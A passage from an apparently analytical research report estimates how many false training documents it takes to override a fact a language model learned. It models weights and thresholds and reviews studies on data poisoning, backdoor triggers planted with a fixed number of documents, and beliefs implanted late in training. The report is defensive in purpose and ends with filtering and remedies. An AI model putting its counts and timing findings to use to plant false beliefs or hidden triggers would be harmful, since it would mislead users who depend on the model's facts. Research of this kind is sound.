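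No 2026 experiment seems to have measured the same thing in pretraining from scratch. Such an experiment would need facts with a known number of true documents, and would add the same number of false ones to corpora of several sizes. The number of true documents would grow with the corpus in one set of runs and stay fixed in another. If the false documents became less effective only when the true ones increased, claim share would be the better predictor. If they were equally effective in both sets, the constant count would apply to attested facts too.

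## How much counter-text an attested fact can withstand

Without a direct test in pretraining, we can only estimate how many false documents would displace a fact stated in a known number of documents. The calculation below is original to this report, and its inputs are assumptions.

It starts from frequency matching. Let T be the number of documents that state the fact, and F the number that state one rival claim. Documents also differ in how much they affect the model, because of their source cues, their wording or their place in the training order. Let w_T and w_F be the average weights that stand for these differences. Then

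odds of the false answer = (F × w_F) / (T × w_T).

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let r = w_F / w_T. The probability of the false answer is rF / (rF + T), and the two answers are equally likely when F = T/r.

| True documents | False documents for a tie, r = 1/3 | Tie, r = 1 | Tie, r = 3 | False documents for a 10% probability, r = 1/3 | 10%, r = 1 | 10%, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
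| 20 | 60 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 670 | 670 | 220 | 74 |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 67,000 | 67,000 | 22,000 | 7,400 |

A ratio of one third might describe forum posts compared with textbooks, and a ratio of three might describe false documents that state their claim more plainly than the true ones do. The numbers differ ninefold between these ratios and 10,000-fold between the obscure fact and the famous one. Unless weights vary much more than this, the number of true documents matters most.

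The 10% columns matter for sampling, where one answer in ten would be false. Under greedy decoding, the model would keep giving the true answer until the false one became equally probable.

### Document counts for real facts

Open search tools can count names in a training corpus, but counting statements is harder. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) used one such tool, Infini-gram, and found an average of about 128,500 mentions for each country or capital in its test questions. Names in its questions about company headquarters averaged about 43,500. Most of those mentions presumably have nothing to do with capitals or headquarters. The counts also vary widely from name to name. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B, and most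 others appear far less.

Counting the passages that contain both names gives a closer estimate of how often a fact is stated. The sports club Csepel SC and its home city, Budapest, appear together in 172 paragraphs, and Paris and France appear together in 31,535 sentences in BERT's training text. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of matching documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question. If the same fraction holds here, about 57 passages place the club in Budapest and about 10,500 place Paris in France. If true and false passages carry equal weight, a tie would take the same number of false passages in each case.

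These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the counts come from different corpora and use different units. Current corpora are thousands of times larger than BERT's, so 200,000 true documents may be too low for a fact as famous as this one. A smaller error arises because training splits long documents into pieces, so two names in the same document may never appear together in training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that counts based on the pieces were about 6% lower than counts based on whole documents.

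Counting the documents that state a fact misses some of the support for it. In the OLMo-2 corpus, countries with more mentions tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore often predict which of two countries is larger from how often each is mentioned, even if no training document compares them.

### Why a preference score is not a weight

The weights can't be taken from the experiments on writing style, because the score in those experiments counts how often one claim was more probable than the other, not by how much. In LLaMA-2, claims from newspaper-style biographies won 64% of comparisons against claims from novel-style ones, but dividing 64 by 36 to get about 1.8 doesn't give a weight ratio.

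Suppose that the log-odds in favour of the newspaper's claim vary from person to person in a bell curve with mean ln r and standard deviation σ. The score is then

score = Φ(ln r / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a score of 64%, ln r must be about 0.36σ. If σ is 0.3, r is 1.1. If σ is 1, r is 1.4, and if σ is 2, r is 2.0. The same score fits all three, and the study doesn't report the spread. With no spread at all, even a ratio of 1.01 would win every comparison.

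The company preferences that Graf and colleagues measured and most belief rates have the same problem, because they are also shares of questions or comparisons. If the false answer is the more probable one, though, its odds are above 1, so r must be greater than T/F.

Calculating a weight requires the probabilities as well as the counts. Krestnikov's arithmetic corpora with random errors provide both. In these corpora, the weight of a correct solution rose from about 1.3 to 2.3 as wrong solutions became more common, although the formula treats the weight as fixed.

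### Comparing the estimate with the experiments

The experiment on false capitals fits the formula best, since the false capital's average score stayed fairly close to its share of the claims in the new text. But the formula fits only if we leave out everything the models had read in pretraining. With 1,000 false statements against 465 true ones, it gives the false capital a probability of 68%. If 200,000 earlier documents also supported each true capital, and each counted as much as a new one, that probability would fall to 0.5%. The formula's assumption that a document counts equally wherever it comes in training therefore fails here.

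The arithmetic models had no earlier training for the formula to leave out, but the formula also wrongly assumes that every question has the same odds. The models' odds varied from problem to problem, so false solutions with a 60% majority won 72% of comparisons rather than all of them.

In Churina and colleagues' experiment on well-known facts, when half of the new texts were true and half were false, only about two in five of the unambiguous answers were false. If 200,000 earlier documents had each counted as much as one of the roughly 900 new texts on each question, the false answer's probability would have been only about 0.2%. The earlier documents evidently still counted, but each counted much less than a new one, so it is wrong to give all true documents the same average weight.

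The results for late documents in *Believe It or Not* differ most from the table. Between 2,000 and 10,000 late documents were enough to implant most claims. If 200,000 earlier documents stated the truth and all documents counted equally, the false claim would have a probability of only 1 to 5%. For 10,000 late documents to outweigh the earlier ones, each would have to count more than 20 times as much. But if only 2,000 earlier documents stated the truth, 10,000 late ones would outweigh them even if each counted a third as much. Nobody counted the true documents for these claims, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from timing.

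Two other assumptions in that experiment are doubtful. The formula includes only documents that state the fact directly, which leaves out the many pages on planets and moons that conflict with a false law of gravity. It also treats all documents on one side as interchangeable. But in *Believe It or Not*, varied documents such as news reports and textbook passages implanted claims better than the same amount of plain explanatory text. Extra documents may also have less effect as they accumulate, as Sutradhar and Roger found for claims given in the prompt.

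### A fixed number or a ratio

Souly and colleagues concluded that whether a model learns a behaviour depends on the number of altered documents, not their percentage. Besides pretraining models from scratch, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with altered examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The model learned the behaviour about equally well at every rate once it had seen the same number of altered examples. Results from the false capitals and from arithmetic problems with consistent errors support the opposing view, that the outcome depends on the ratio of false to true text.

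The formula can fit both, because T is zero for a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else. Souly and colleagues' models also mostly behaved normally when given a similar-looking phrase. The behaviour was tied to the exact trigger, and training on other text put little pressure on the model to unlearn it.

Since 100 documents were not enough even with T at zero, the formula also needs a minimum, k₀, below which a model doesn't learn the association at all. Adding it gives

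false documents needed for a tie ≈ the larger of k₀ and T/r.

Suppose that the minimum k₀ is 250 and the ratio r is 1. A fact with 20 true documents can then withstand 250 false ones, and a fact with 2,000 can withstand 2,000. If the corpus grows tenfold and the true documents grow with it, the first fact has 200 true documents but can still withstand only 250 false ones, while the second has 20,000 and can withstand 20,000. The limit is therefore a fixed number when a fact has few true documents, and it grows in proportion to them once r times their number exceeds k₀.

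A larger corpus doesn't always contain more true documents about a given fact. A larger crawl will contain many more pages about Paris, but perhaps no more about a village election in 1974. The number of false documents needed to override a fact about that election could stay the same however large the corpus becomes.

The minimum for a factual claim is unknown. The 250 documents contained gibberish, so they are a poor model for a false date in a biography. Liu and colleagues found a threshold of similar magnitude, 108 documents, for recall in English, though it was a poor guide to single facts. If a similar threshold applies, a model may never have learned a fact that appears in 20 documents, and false text would supply an answer where the model had none instead of replacing one.

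Late in training, the absolute number of false documents matters more than their ratio to true ones, but for a different reason. When a stage of training contains no true statements about a claim, only the weakened influence of earlier text opposes the false documents, and adding unrelated web pages doesn't strengthen that influence. The ratio matters again when the same stage includes true documents, as it did for the false capitals.

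### Whether famous facts are harder to change

The formula implies that famous facts are harder to displace, because more documents state them. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning experiments on popular and obscure subjects. Churina and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but nearly all of their questions were common knowledge, so their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of fame.

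Better evidence on that side comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of 432,562 verified facts, linking facts that share a name. They then fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false versions of selected facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. Afterwards, they tested each model on facts one to five links away that it had previously answered correctly. In all four models, answers about popular facts were more likely to become wrong than answers about unpopular ones.

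This result doesn't contradict the formula, which concerns facts that the false text directly opposes. The facts that became wrong here were collateral damage, since the false text was about other facts. The definition of popularity also differs. Zhang and colleagues measured how many facts in the network have the same answer, so the country of an obscure village could count as a popular fact because many other facts share that country as their answer. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't show how often anyone states the whole fact.

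The damage also seems too broad to be specific to related knowledge. In Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the previously correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away. In a separate test, the same model was trained on 100 false facts at once. It then gave wrong answers to 89.9% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly and that shared no names with those facts. Some of this could be a change in how the model phrases its answers, since the scoring accepted only an exact match with the right answer or a known alias.

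*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined facts that researchers had changed directly in a model's weights. Later fine-tuning tended to erase changes involving rare terms, and the model then often gave a more common word of a similar kind instead of its original answer. These observations, which come from reading individual examples, suggest that frequent terms are more stable. They also suggest that weakening a false claim does not necessarily restore the true one, a possibility that a formula with only two answers leaves out.

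When text contradicts a fact directly, the better evidence favours the formula's prediction that famous facts are harder to change. Zhang and colleagues' finding matters more to developers who update a model, because training on one set of facts may damage well-known facts they didn't mean to change.

### Measuring and adding true text

Suppose a search of a corpus finds 6,000 documents that contain both names in a fact, and 2,000 of them state the fact. Another 300 documents state one rival claim. With equal weights (r = 1), the false claim has a probability of 13%. That probability is about 5% if r is one third and 31% if r is three. Counting all 6,000 matches as true statements would also give about 5%, so this counting error can matter as much as a threefold error in the weights.

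Doubling the true documents would lower the 13% to 7%, and so would removing 150 of the false ones. Lowering it to 1% would take about 27,700 more true documents or the removal of about 280 false ones. Removal is more efficient whenever false documents are the minority, provided a filter can find them. Graf and colleagues suggest that filters treat readers' comments separately from the main text of a page and compare copies of the page from different dates. Developers can't rely on having a model rewrite their web text to remove false claims, because about two thirds of the biased claims in Graf and colleagues' test survived rewriting.

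Added text has the most effect on facts that few documents cover. If 20 documents state a fact and 20 contradict it, another 180 true documents lower the false claim's probability from 50% to 9%. For a fact with 200,000 documents, the same addition would change almost nothing. Graf and colleagues also warn that a given amount of false text could make up a larger share of the available text in languages with less text online. A model could reliably state a fact in English but be almost as likely to state the false claim in one of those languages, although some knowledge transfers between languages.

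These figures assume that new true documents are as effective as the old ones, but adding relevant documents didn't guarantee recall in experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues. Changing existing text can also help. In the same study, the models' gender bias fell when the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions.

Rehearsing a few facts during later training may be enough to reduce forgetting. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers to a small set of questions with common answers. This lowered the average share of previously correct answers that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% when they chose the questions at random. As few as five questions had some effect. About two thirds of the answers still became wrong, so this kind of rehearsal cannot replace keeping true statements about the affected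 facts in the training mix.

A defender has to sample many answers or read the probabilities directly to see such changes, because the greedy answer is the same whether a false claim has a probability of 7% or 45%.
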